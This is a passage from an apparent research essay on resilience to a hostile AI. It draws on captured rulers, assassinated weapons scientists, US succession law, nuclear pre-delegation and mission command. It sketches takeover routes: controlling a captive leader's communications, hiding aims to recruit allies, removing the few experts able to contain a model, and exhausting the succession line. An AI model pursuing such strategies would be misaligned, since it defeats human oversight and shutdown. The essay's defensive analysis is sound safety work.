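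The arrangement broke down in May 1520, after Spanish soldiers massacred people at a religious festival. Cortés released Moctezuma's brother, Cuitláhuac, hoping that he would calm the city. Cuitláhuac led the revolt instead, and the nobles made him emperor. Moctezuma died soon afterwards. According to Spanish accounts, he was killed by stones thrown by his own subjects, but Kokotajlo and many others think the Spaniards murdered him. By then he was no longer of use to the Spaniards, because the Aztecs had an emperor who was free. The Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses.

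In Peru the captive was useful for longer. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, and seized him there. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby but did not attack, perhaps for fear that the Spanish would kill him. His subjects kept obeying him for about eight months. They brought a huge ransom in gold and silver, and on his orders they killed his brother Huáscar, whom he had just defeated in a civil war. Huáscar's death left the empire without the person who had the best claim to replace Atahualpa.

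Pizarro then executed Atahualpa and looked for an emperor who would cooperate. He eventually chose Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and raised an army that besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months. His forces destroyed several columns of reinforcements but could not retake the city. The Spaniards did not defeat the last Inca ruler until 1572.

### Disease, civil war and allies

Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. A few years before Pizarro came to Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which led to the war between Atahualpa and Huáscar. The epidemic had in effect decapitated the empire before the Spanish captured its ruler, and many of Huáscar's supporters were glad to see Atahualpa imprisoned.

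In Mexico, smallpox struck in 1520, only after Cortés had captured and lost Moctezuma. It can't explain why people obeyed Moctezuma in captivity, but it helps explain why Tenochtitlan fell the following year. It killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had been emperor for about 80 days.

Kokotajlo at first responded by adding a caveat that small forces might win in this way only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. His essay has a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with no help from plague or civil war. Afonso's case is a fair reply on whether small forces can beat large ones, but it doesn't help much with the question of captive leaders, because he won by taking ports.

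The size of the Inca population gives Kokotajlo some support. If disease had killed nine out of ten people in the empire, the survivors would still have outnumbered 168 Spaniards by thousands to one. But an epidemic on that scale also kills officials and messengers and breaks up armies, so the survivors would have been much less able to organize resistance than an intact society of the same size.

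The Spaniards also relied on local allies. Kokotajlo estimates that the army that took Tenochtitlan in 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He counts these alliances as proof of Spanish cunning, but they also show that Cortés needed a large population that already wanted the empire to fall. A hostile AI would have to find or create a similar group, and it might be harder to recruit people against humanity than against a neighbouring city. Concealing its aims would make this easier, as it did for the Spaniards, who promised their allies rights that they later took away.

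### When a captive is worth having

Atahualpa was valuable as a hostage because the Incas kept obeying him and nobody else could easily give orders in his place. Moctezuma lost his value when the Aztecs chose Cuitláhuac as their new ruler. In Spain's 1981 coup attempt, the captive ministers were of little use because the king was free and the army obeyed him.

China's Ming dynasty deliberately reduced a captured emperor's value as a hostage by replacing him. In 1449 a Mongol leader, Esen, destroyed a Chinese army and captured the Zhengtong emperor, who was traveling with it. Esen took him to fortified frontier towns and demanded that they open their gates, but the commanders refused. Within weeks, officials in Beijing put the emperor's brother on the throne and prepared to defend the city. Esen attacked Beijing, failed to take it, and sent the former emperor home the next year.

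The Ming officials had a big advantage because everybody knew the emperor was a prisoner. If a hostile AI secretly controlled what a president saw and said, officials would have no reason to refuse the president's orders or name a replacement.

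## Killing or removing scientists to stop a program

Technical experts are harder to replace than most politicians and generals, because a successor needs the same skill, which no law or ceremony can transfer. The officials in Beijing replaced a captured emperor within weeks because a new emperor mainly needed other people to accept him. But a laboratory can often keep working for months after losing an expert, while an army waiting for an order may be stuck the same day.

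### Skill that nobody has written down

Some of what experts know is in books and computer files, and anyone who obtains these can copy it. The rest is tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi to define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody could.

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi examine tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, drawing on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The interviewees said a new designer with a good physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found that it couldn't be done. These accounts cast doubt on the common assumption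 that any country with the right materials could build a weapon from the literature because the physics has been public for decades.

By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. (Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, puts the number at the height of the Cold War at only fifty.)

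The designers' testimony is suspect because many of them were arguing against a nuclear test ban at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of experience. The history of the bomb is better evidence. The first plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States designed the bomb, had room for about forty people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because practical engineering turned out to be much harder than the physicists expected. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the American bomb from a spy's detailed description, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought a lot of advanced equipment in the 1980s, but a shortage of skilled people still held it back.

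These times overstate the difficulty of replacing designers, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material. Lost skill can also be recreated. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs with little personal contact with anyone who had done it before, although it helped that they knew it was possible. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will slow a weapons program but probably not stop it, and adds that machines gradually take over skilled work. Copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

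MacKenzie thinks the skill of designing nuclear weapons might disappear if nobody practised it for about two generations. Killing some of the designers is less likely to erase the skill, because the survivors can train others. If a country had fifty designers and training took ten years, losing five would be painful, and losing forty-five could set the country back a decade.

### Measuring the loss

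The economist Fabian Waldinger compared the loss of scientists with the loss of their buildings. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs damaged some of the same universities during the war. Neither happened because a department was doing poor research, so both come close to natural experiments.

Waldinger reports in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) that losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second to about the 48th. Losing the very best scientists did the most harm, partly because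 they had attracted other good ones.

So people mattered about four times as much as buildings in the short run, and even more later. The gap may be smaller today in fields that depend on expensive equipment, including most work on advanced AI. The universities also had to recruit under a dictatorship that kept excluding many of the best candidates. And the scientists Germany lost could work for its enemies. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum in 1940 that helped persuade the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible.

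Scientists' sudden deaths are a closer match for decapitation. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American medical researchers who died suddenly while still active. It compared their collaborators, 5,267 pairs in all, with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. The bereaved collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall was steeper for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. It was no steeper when the dead scientist had been well connected to the main funding agency, which suggests that collaborators suffered from losing the scientist's ideas rather than the scientist's influence.

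*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later measured how 452 star scientists' deaths, some of which were expected, affected whole fields. It compared 3,076 small research fields in which those scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose stars had survived. Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. After five years, the outsiders' extra papers had fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

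Many of the new papers came from people in other fields, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think these newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a famous living scientist. The death of a leading expert can therefore help a field, even though it harms the expert's collaborators.

This kind of recovery needs outsiders who can read the published work and continue it in their own laboratories. Fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's former collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled funding and journals. A secret weapons program, or a company that keeps its AI models to itself, is closed to outsiders. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work.

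### A gun, some rockets and a bombing raid

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, was building Iraq a gun with a barrel about 150 metres long when he was shot dead in Brussels in March 1990. Many people suspect Israel, but nobody has proved it. His company soon closed, and the gun was never finished.

Bull's project was unusually vulnerable to the loss of one man. It was small, it had no working full-size gun to copy, and few engineers shared his experience or his faith in the idea. But his death was only one of the things that stopped it. Less than three weeks later, British customs officers seized parts of the barrel, and in August Iraq invaded Kuwait, which led to an embargo and then a war. Either the seizure or the invasion's consequences could have ended the project even if Bull had lived.

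Egypt's rocket program in the 1960s also relied on a few foreigners, mainly German engineers, some of whom had worked on Hitler's missiles. After Egypt tested its first rockets in July 1962, Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, responded with threats and bombs. The attacks killed several people, but most of the leading engineers survived and many kept working. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two people working for the Mossad, and the scandal led the agency's director to resign. West Germany then drew many of the engineers home with job offers, and Egypt was running short of money. By the late 1960s the program had faded without producing a reliable guidance system.

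The threats may have made the job offers more attractive, so their effects are hard to separate. But whether the Germans left out of fear or for a better salary, Egypt lost their skills and had few engineers of its own who could take over.

The British raid on Peenemünde, the German rocket centre on the Baltic, came too late to stop the rocket program. On the night of 17 to 18 August 1943, nearly 600 bombers attacked the centre, and the housing of its scientists and engineers was one of their main targets. The raid killed Walter Thiel, who led engine development, but Wernher von Braun and most other senior staff survived. Most of the roughly 700 dead were foreign labourers in a nearby camp.

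Historians usually put the delay to the V-2 rocket at about two months. Much of this came from damage to the site and from moving production into tunnels, safe from further raids. Thiel's death probably added little, because the rocket had already flown successfully in October 1942 and his engine was largely finished. The remaining work was mainly manufacturing, and Germany began firing V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. Losing Thiel five years earlier might have delayed the program much more.

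### Iran's nuclear scientists

No country has lost more nuclear scientists to attacks than Iran. Six were killed before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and then in 2020, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The institute, an American research group generally sympathetic to the case for stopping Iran's program by force, judges that these deaths disrupted the program at first but were manageable in the long run.

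Iran also faced sabotage and sanctions in the years of the killings. A computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Between 2010 and 2013, Iran still roughly doubled the number it had installed. Most of the dead scientists had worked on problems connected with weapons, so a count of centrifuges would not reflect their loss, though the increase is often taken as proof that the killings failed.

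Diplomacy had a larger effect, and inspectors could check it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. The American government estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The effect lasted only as long as the agreement did, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew.

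In November 2020, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had organized Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Within a week, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment. By the following April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. The killing may have damaged the secret side of the program, but the part that outsiders could see sped up.

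Israel killed far more scientists during the war of June 2025, though counts differ. The institute identified 19 dead, 11 of whom the Israeli army had listed as senior nuclear scientists. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites Israel's ambassador to France as saying that at least 14 were killed, and Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that nine of the ten most senior died on the first night. The 19 included people who were not bomb experts, among them a scientist's wife and an AI researcher who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

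The estimates of delay are even further apart, and none of them measures the loss of scientists by itself. According to Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the program might have lost only months. The Israeli army's official estimate was more than two years, according to JINSA's *Israel believes Iranian nuclear program was set back by years*. An army spokesman said that nobody could replace the dead scientists, but the estimate also covered the bombed sites. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the length of the setback depends on whether the strikes destroyed the underground facilities and put the uranium out of reach.

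It may be impossible to estimate how long the killings delayed an Iranian bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The scientists were therefore not working towards a date that their deaths could push back. Anyone estimating the delay has to guess how fast they would have worked if Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb, and how fast their successors would.

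The institute makes the best case that the killings in 2025 did lasting damage. It argues that the program was so secret that probably only a few people understood how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive, so successors may have fewer written records to learn from. Israel warned other scientists that they would die if they worked on weapons, and this threat could do more damage to the program than the deaths if it keeps talented young physicists away.

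But the men who were killed had had a long time to prepare for their replacement. Iran's organized weapons project officially ended in 2003, and the institute describes meetings that summer at which the project's leaders agreed to preserve their knowledge by documenting past work, keeping their staff, and moving some of the research into universities. Two of the participants were among those killed in 2025. The 11 men on the Israeli list were 60 years old on average, and ten had held university posts, so many of their former students are presumably still working. The president of one university that lost five scientists said Iran could fill the gap, but that it would take time. This is more believable than another official's boast that hundreds of scientists could step in.

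The war of 2026 brought months of further bombing. In August, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that the main sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs after further processing. According to Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai said in November that the strikes had significantly delayed the program but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild. Iranian state media claim that no attack can erase the country's knowledge, for example in PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026). Iran would want its enemies to believe this whether or not it was true. How much skill it has lost will become clear only if it tries to build a bomb.

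### The people who understand an AI

People trying to stop a hostile AI might need to shut it down, contain it or, later, rebuild safer systems. These jobs need different skills, some much rarer than others.

Of the ways to resist a hostile AI, shutting down a data centre is the least vulnerable to the loss of experts. Thousands of technicians and electrical engineers know how to cut the power to one, and operators have written procedures for it because maintenance sometimes requires it. Getting somebody with authority to order the shutdown is harder.

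Rebuilding also takes many people. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models credits more than 500 contributors, and the Chinese company DeepSeek lists about 200 on its report for V3, from the same year. Several companies in more than one country have built advanced models, so no single team holds all the skill. Some of that skill is tacit, and engineers could not recover it from a published report alone, just as the Soviet engineers needed more than a description of the bomb. But rebuilding can usually wait until the AI is under control.

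Containment, which means limiting what an AI can do without turning everything off, is the job most likely to depend on a few people. Somebody has to judge which odd behaviour is a real warning, what the system has access to, and which restrictions it could get around. MacKenzie's weapons designers relied on similar judgment, which came from long experience with particular designs and their failures.

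Little direct evidence exists on how many people have this skill. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide were working full time on technical AI safety. They worked on many different problems, and most had never examined the internals of the leading companies' unreleased models. The number who could help contain one particular model in its first days of misbehaviour must be much smaller, perhaps a few dozen or fewer, but this is a guess. Even a large, well-funded field can depend on a group that small, as the fifty good weapons designers in the United States show.

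AI experts should be quicker to train than weapons designers in one respect, because nobody has ten years of experience with a six-month-old model. A capable engineer from a rival company would not start ten years behind, but would still need access to the model, its records and the tools for monitoring it. Companies could arrange this access in advance with a government institute or with one another, which would let in the kind of outsiders who revived the medical fields. Sharing access would also give more people the chance to leak or misuse a dangerous model.

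Companies can also protect themselves by having several people with each skill. Suppose containing a model takes five different skills, and two people have each one. If three of those ten people are lost at random, the chance of losing both people with the same skill is one in three. With three people for each skill, if three of the fifteen are lost at random, the chance of losing everyone with the same skill is only about 1 percent. An attacker who knew which people shared a skill could target them, but would still have to remove all of them. The extra people help less if they all work in the same building.

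Tacit skills also fade when people stop using them. If engineers leave most monitoring of AI systems to other AI systems, fewer engineers will learn to recognize when something is wrong. A company could then lose the ability to contain its own models even if it kept all its employees.

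## Succession laws and continuity-of-government plans

Continuity of government covers the laws, plans and facilities that keep lawful authority working after a government loses its leaders. Governments can prepare for that loss more thoroughly than laboratories can prepare for losing their experts, because a law can make somebody president in minutes.

A continuity plan needs a living person with lawful authority, a way for that person to reach the people who carry out orders, and proof that the person is who he or she claims to be. American debate has mostly been about who comes next in line, but proof can be just as hard to secure. *The Armageddon Plan* (2004), by the journalist James Mann, describes secret exercises in which the Reagan administration rehearsed sending three teams out of Washington, each with a cabinet member ready to become president after a nuclear attack. The planners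 wondered how anyone would know that a little-known secretary of agriculture or commerce was really in command. One suggestion was for the new president to order a submarine to surface, which only someone who controlled the armed forces could do.

### The American line of succession

Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, 18 people are in line to replace a president. The vice president comes first, then the Speaker of the House of Representatives, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, who by custom is the longest-serving senator of the majority party. The 15 cabinet secretaries follow, in the order in which Congress created their departments.

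The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, gave the country its first procedure for dealing with a president who is alive but cannot do the job. The Continuity of Government Commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) reports that after Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, only his wife and a close adviser passed on his wishes for the remaining seventeen months of his term. Now the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they would first have to know something was wrong. The amendment also has no procedure for replacing a disabled president when the vice president is dead.

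When nearly everyone in the presidential line of succession gathers in one place, as for the State of the Union address, one cabinet member stays away as the designated survivor. In April 2026 a gunman tried to attack Donald Trump at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in a Washington hotel. SBS's *'Very rare': Trump's succession protocol breach, amid 'designated survivor' questions* reports that at least 13 of the 18 people in the line were there. The White House had not named a designated survivor. Reuters' *White House* reports the press secretary's explanation that several cabinet members were already not planning to attend.

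Ornstein and Marshall write in *Our Perilous Succession Process* that Charles Grassley, the 92-year-old president pro tempore, was the only person in the line of succession not at the dinner. This conflicts with the press secretary's explanation, but they are right that Grassley would have become acting president if the attack had killed everyone in the room. Naming a cabinet member as designated survivor would not have changed that, because the president pro tempore ranks above the whole cabinet.

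Federal agencies have their own orders of succession. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), which replaced a 2017 directive, contains the public rules for them. Every agency must appoint a senior official to coordinate continuity and make somebody accountable for each function that has to keep running. In an emergency, an agency can move its staff to another site or hand the work to another office. *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a review of all national continuity policy within 180 days. Presidents keep much of this policy secret, so parts of it may have changed since then without public notice.

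Many states passed succession laws during the Cold War, when they feared that a nuclear attack would kill their officials. Some of these laws have each state legislator name between three and seven stand-ins in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives has no similar system.

### Months without a House

American posts differ enormously in replacement time.

| Post | Who fills it | Likely replacement time |
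|---|---|---|
| President | The next person in line | Minutes or hours, if people know who is alive |
| Head of a department | The department's next official | Hours |
| Senator | The governor, in most states | Days |
| Supreme Court justice | The president and the Senate | Weeks or months |
| House member | Voters | About four months |

The House is slow to replace members because the Constitution lets only voters fill its seats. After Representative Donald Payne Jr. of New Jersey died in April 2024, his district took 147 days to elect a successor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Vacancies*. The House also needs a majority of its members, normally 218, to do business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* warned that the House might be unable to act for months if hundreds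 of members died at once.

In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring states to hold special elections within 49 days once the Speaker announces more than 100 House vacancies. *Elections* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that 19 of the 33 state election officials who answered its survey had not known the law existed. Under the law, states are supposed to send ballots to soldiers and citizens overseas within 15 days of the announcement. That would leave those voters 34 days, but another federal law generally requires 45. One official thought the election would be possible only if the 2005 law overrode the 45-day requirement.

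The House also changed its rules in 2005 to allow a much smaller quorum after a catastrophe. Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026) quotes Brian Baird, a former congressman who has campaigned on the subject since 2001, calling this "totally unconstitutional". A.B. Culvahouse, who co-chaired a renewed version of the commission, said in Roll Call that if an attack also killed the president and vice president, 11 surviving House members could elect a Speaker, who would then become president.

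The renewed commission wants a constitutional amendment, which Shalala (2022), a co-chair of the commission, explained to a House committee in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*. Each member would list possible replacements, one of whom would serve until a special election. A replacement would take over after any death, because in the confusion following an attack nobody might know whether the number of dead had reached some threshold. The replacements would probably resemble the members they replaced, so killing members of one party would no longer hand control of the House to the other. Congress has not adopted the idea.

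An empty House might do little harm in the first days of an AI crisis, because soldiers and federal agencies take their orders from the president, but it would matter more after that. Within three days of the 2001 attacks, Congress had approved 40 billion dollars in emergency spending and authorized military force. If the House could not meet, a president would have to fight a hostile AI for months without new money or powers, and there would be fewer checks on any abuse of the president's existing powers.

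### Which president to obey

In a scenario written by the Continuity of Government Commission, a plane hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address. At 9:45 p.m. military officers tell the secretary of agriculture, the designated survivor, that they cannot find anyone else in the line of succession. The secretary waits until 11 p.m. to take the oath because the president may still be alive. At noon the next day the injured Speaker replaces the secretary. The president then wakes up and takes the job back but collapses again. An undersecretary of state serves briefly, until the Senate elects a new president pro tempore, who becomes the fifth person to take over in about a week.

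The commissioners combined unlikely events to expose as many gaps as possible, so the scenario can't be used to estimate how often any of this would happen. But some of the legal problems could arise in a much simpler emergency. A Speaker who could not be found at first, or who declined the presidency, can return later and displace a cabinet member who is acting as president. Ornstein (2026), in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven't Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, points out that this would let a Speaker blackmail the acting president. The threat of displacement could also weaken the acting president's orders, because a general told to black out several states might prefer to wait a day and see who was in office.

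The law is also unclear about who would be president if the secretary of agriculture took over while the secretary of state was alive but out of contact. Each could claim the office, so isolating an official could create a dispute that killing that official would not.

The original commission recommended removing congressional leaders from the line of succession and adding people outside Washington whom the Senate had confirmed for the purpose. Its successor agreed about the congressional leaders but would rely on the cabinet alone. President Harry Truman put the Speaker ahead of the cabinet in 1947 because voters elect the Speaker and not the secretaries. This is a reasonable argument about legitimacy, but only people in one district vote for the Speaker, who may belong to the party that lost the presidential election.

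### Authority given in advance

A government can also protect itself through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to act if they cannot reach their superiors. Nuclear states have thought hard about this because an enemy would have a strong reason to kill a leader if that one death could prevent retaliation.

Each new British prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The instructions are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgment. Nobody needs to authenticate a last-minute order, because the letter is already on board. The commander's main difficulty is judging whether the government is gone, since the only evidence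 may be a lack of communication from Britain.

The Soviet Union's partly automatic nuclear launch system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the country's missiles. The Soviets had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

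North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Outsiders do not know whether any machinery or standing orders exist to do this. Even if neither exists, the law may be useful to Kim Jong Un as long as his enemies think one might.

Pre-delegation makes killing a leader less useful, but it also lets more people start a war by mistake. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that American instructions once called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. President Lyndon Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968 after his advisers warned that they were dangerous.

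Pre-delegation can reduce one risk of a mistaken launch, because a leader who expects retaliation to happen anyway has less reason to launch missiles in response to an ambiguous radar warning. Some of Perimeter's designers defended the system on these grounds.

The same trade-off would apply to shutting down an AI. Suppose ten regional officials can each order a shutdown alone, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken shutdown is about 10 percent a year. Now suppose they can order a shutdown only while out of contact with the capital, which happens by accident one day a year. If mistakes are no more likely on that day than on any other, the annual risk falls to about 1 in 4,000.

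The officials would be more likely to make mistakes on that day because they would be frightened and short of information. A hostile AI might also cut them off on purpose. After two or three needless shutdowns, a government might take away their authority, which would make the country easier to paralyze later.

Legislatures can also delegate powers in advance. On 9 April 1940, hours after Germany invaded Norway, the Norwegian parliament gave the government wide powers to act until parliament could meet again. The king and his ministers eventually set up a government in exile in London. About 1,000 Norwegian merchant ships were outside German control, and their captains ignored orders from Vidkun Quisling's rival government to sail home or to neutral ports. The captains knew the king had publicly refused to accept Quisling, and they had Allied ports to sail to.

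### Two orders on 11 September 2001

The September 11 attacks were the most serious real test of the American system. The official account, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

At about 9:45 a.m. on September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the Federal Aviation Administration's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, and he did not wait for approval from his superiors. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

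The order to shoot down hijacked planes went much less smoothly. President George W. Bush had been visiting a school in Florida, and on Air Force One his line to the White House kept cutting out. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorized the military to shoot. Cheney said Bush had already approved this by telephone, but the inquiry found no documentary evidence of that call. Bush confirmed the order in a call at 10:18.

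Regional air defence commanders received the shootdown order at 10:31, after the last hijacked plane had crashed at 10:03. They did not pass it to the fighter pilots over New York and Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Other fighters took off from a base near Washington at the Secret Service's request, with permission to fire but without Bush's or Cheney's knowledge.

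On the morning of September 11, 2001, all of the US leaders were alive and nobody was attacking their communications. The shoot-down order still failed to reach some fighter pilots, while others received similar authority from outside the military chain of command. Ben Sliney's order to land all civilian aircraft succeeded largely because air traffic controllers were already talking to the planes and knew how to land them. It was also fairly easy to reverse, and flights began to resume within days. An official trying to shut down data centres nationwide would have a better chance if the operators had a similar routine to follow.

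Exercises had not prepared the air defenders well. The defenders had practised against hijacked airliners, but the inquiry found that planners had assumed the planes would come from abroad, which would have given the defenders more time. Exercises are better at exposing practical faults. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, ordered a surprise test of the plan for evacuating the president, and the helicopter arrived far later than it was supposed to.

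The government has since improved how it reaches the public. FEMA's *National Continuity Programs* (2020) describes an alert system that sends authenticated warnings and lets the president address the country quickly. But authentication proves only that a message came through the official channel. In January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii used the real system to send a false warning of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

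### Continuity plans against a hostile AI

These plans are mostly designed for a recognizable attack that leaves some communications working and then stops. Under FEMA's directive, an agency prepares, activates its plan, keeps essential work going and finally settles into a "new normal". A bombing fits this sequence well, but an attack by a hostile AI might not. If the AI's first attack looked like an accident or the work of a foreign state, officials might activate the wrong plan or none at all.

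Moving to another site protects officials from a bomb, but not from an attacker inside the network that connects the sites. The renewed commission's proposal to let Congress meet remotely has the same weakness. Shalala describes it as a solution for disasters that keep members from gathering in person, and it would work well in a pandemic. But an AI that could disrupt or fake a video call might prevent such a meeting or make people doubt its results.

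An AI might also keep attacking until the line of succession ran out. The order is public, so the AI would know who came next. A government could keep some successors secret, but then few people would recognize the new president, which was the problem in Mann's exercises. American presidents carry a card of codes that identifies them to nuclear commanders. There is no public sign of a similar system for orders to power companies or data centres.

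Pre-delegated nuclear retaliation would be especially dangerous if an AI killed a country's leaders. It is meant to deter enemies that have cities and armies to lose, and an AI might have neither. A commander who thought another country was responsible could follow standing orders to retaliate and start a war between states that needed to cooperate against the AI.

It is less clear who would be in charge of shutting the AI down instead. Since 2015 the US energy secretary has been able to issue emergency orders to power companies once the president declares a grid security emergency. Congress meant this authority for protecting the grid, so a secretary who used it to cut off an AI's electricity might have to defend the decision in court. A little-known acting secretary might hesitate to use it that way.

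Proposals for AI emergencies have so far focused on warning and coordination. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends a government unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. It also recommends deciding each agency's responsibilities in advance, setting triggers for emergency plans, and holding regular drills. These steps would help, but someone above the unit must still be able to give orders when it raises an alert.

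Gruetzemacher would let only the highest political authority order the harshest shutdowns, and argues that leaders will be more willing to order them if food supplies, medicines and the government itself can survive the damage. The same preparations would make it safer to delegate shutdown authority in advance, because a mistaken shutdown would do less harm. A country whose hospitals could manage for a week without the grid could let regional officials disconnect data centres for a few hours when they lost contact with the capital, but still allow only the president or a successor to order a national blackout.

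## Military command that works without the commander

An official with delegated shutdown powers can use only the powers that somebody thought to delegate, but army officers who lose contact with headquarters often face situations that nobody planned for. Many armies try to prepare for this through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them choose the means.

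### How mission command works

The US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) gives an example from April 1864, when Ulysses S. Grant commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War. Grant wrote to William Sherman, asking him to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He explained how this fitted the wider plan and left Sherman to decide how to do it. Sherman replied with his own plan, which let Grant check that Sherman had understood.

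Modern orders follow similar steps. The commander writes a short statement of intent, giving the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, and subordinates plan how to get there. If the plan no longer fits the situation, they should propose a change to the commander. If they can't make contact, the manual requires them to depart from their orders and do whatever best serves the intent. They should first consider whether the loss of coordination with everyone else would make acting alone do more harm than good.

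A commander's intent can therefore guide subordinates after the commander is dead, but it also limits them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command in the Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* stresses that subordinates must still act in line with what their superior wanted. For example, a captain can find a new way to hold a bridge but cannot decide that the army has been fighting the wrong enemy.

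### From Prussia to the present

The idea grew out of Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force and wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. The German army wrote his approach into its regulations in 1888.

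The American and British armies have adopted mission command. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) summarizes the British doctrine as combining freedom for subordinates with responsiveness to direction from above.

Armies find mission command easier to adopt than to practise. Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) found mixed success in the American, British and Israeli armies. According to The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019), Shamir identified two gaps. Each army picks the parts of mission command that suit its culture, and then its institutions pull everyday practice away even from that version. An American general, Stephen Townsend, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training that left junior officers little chance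 to lead.

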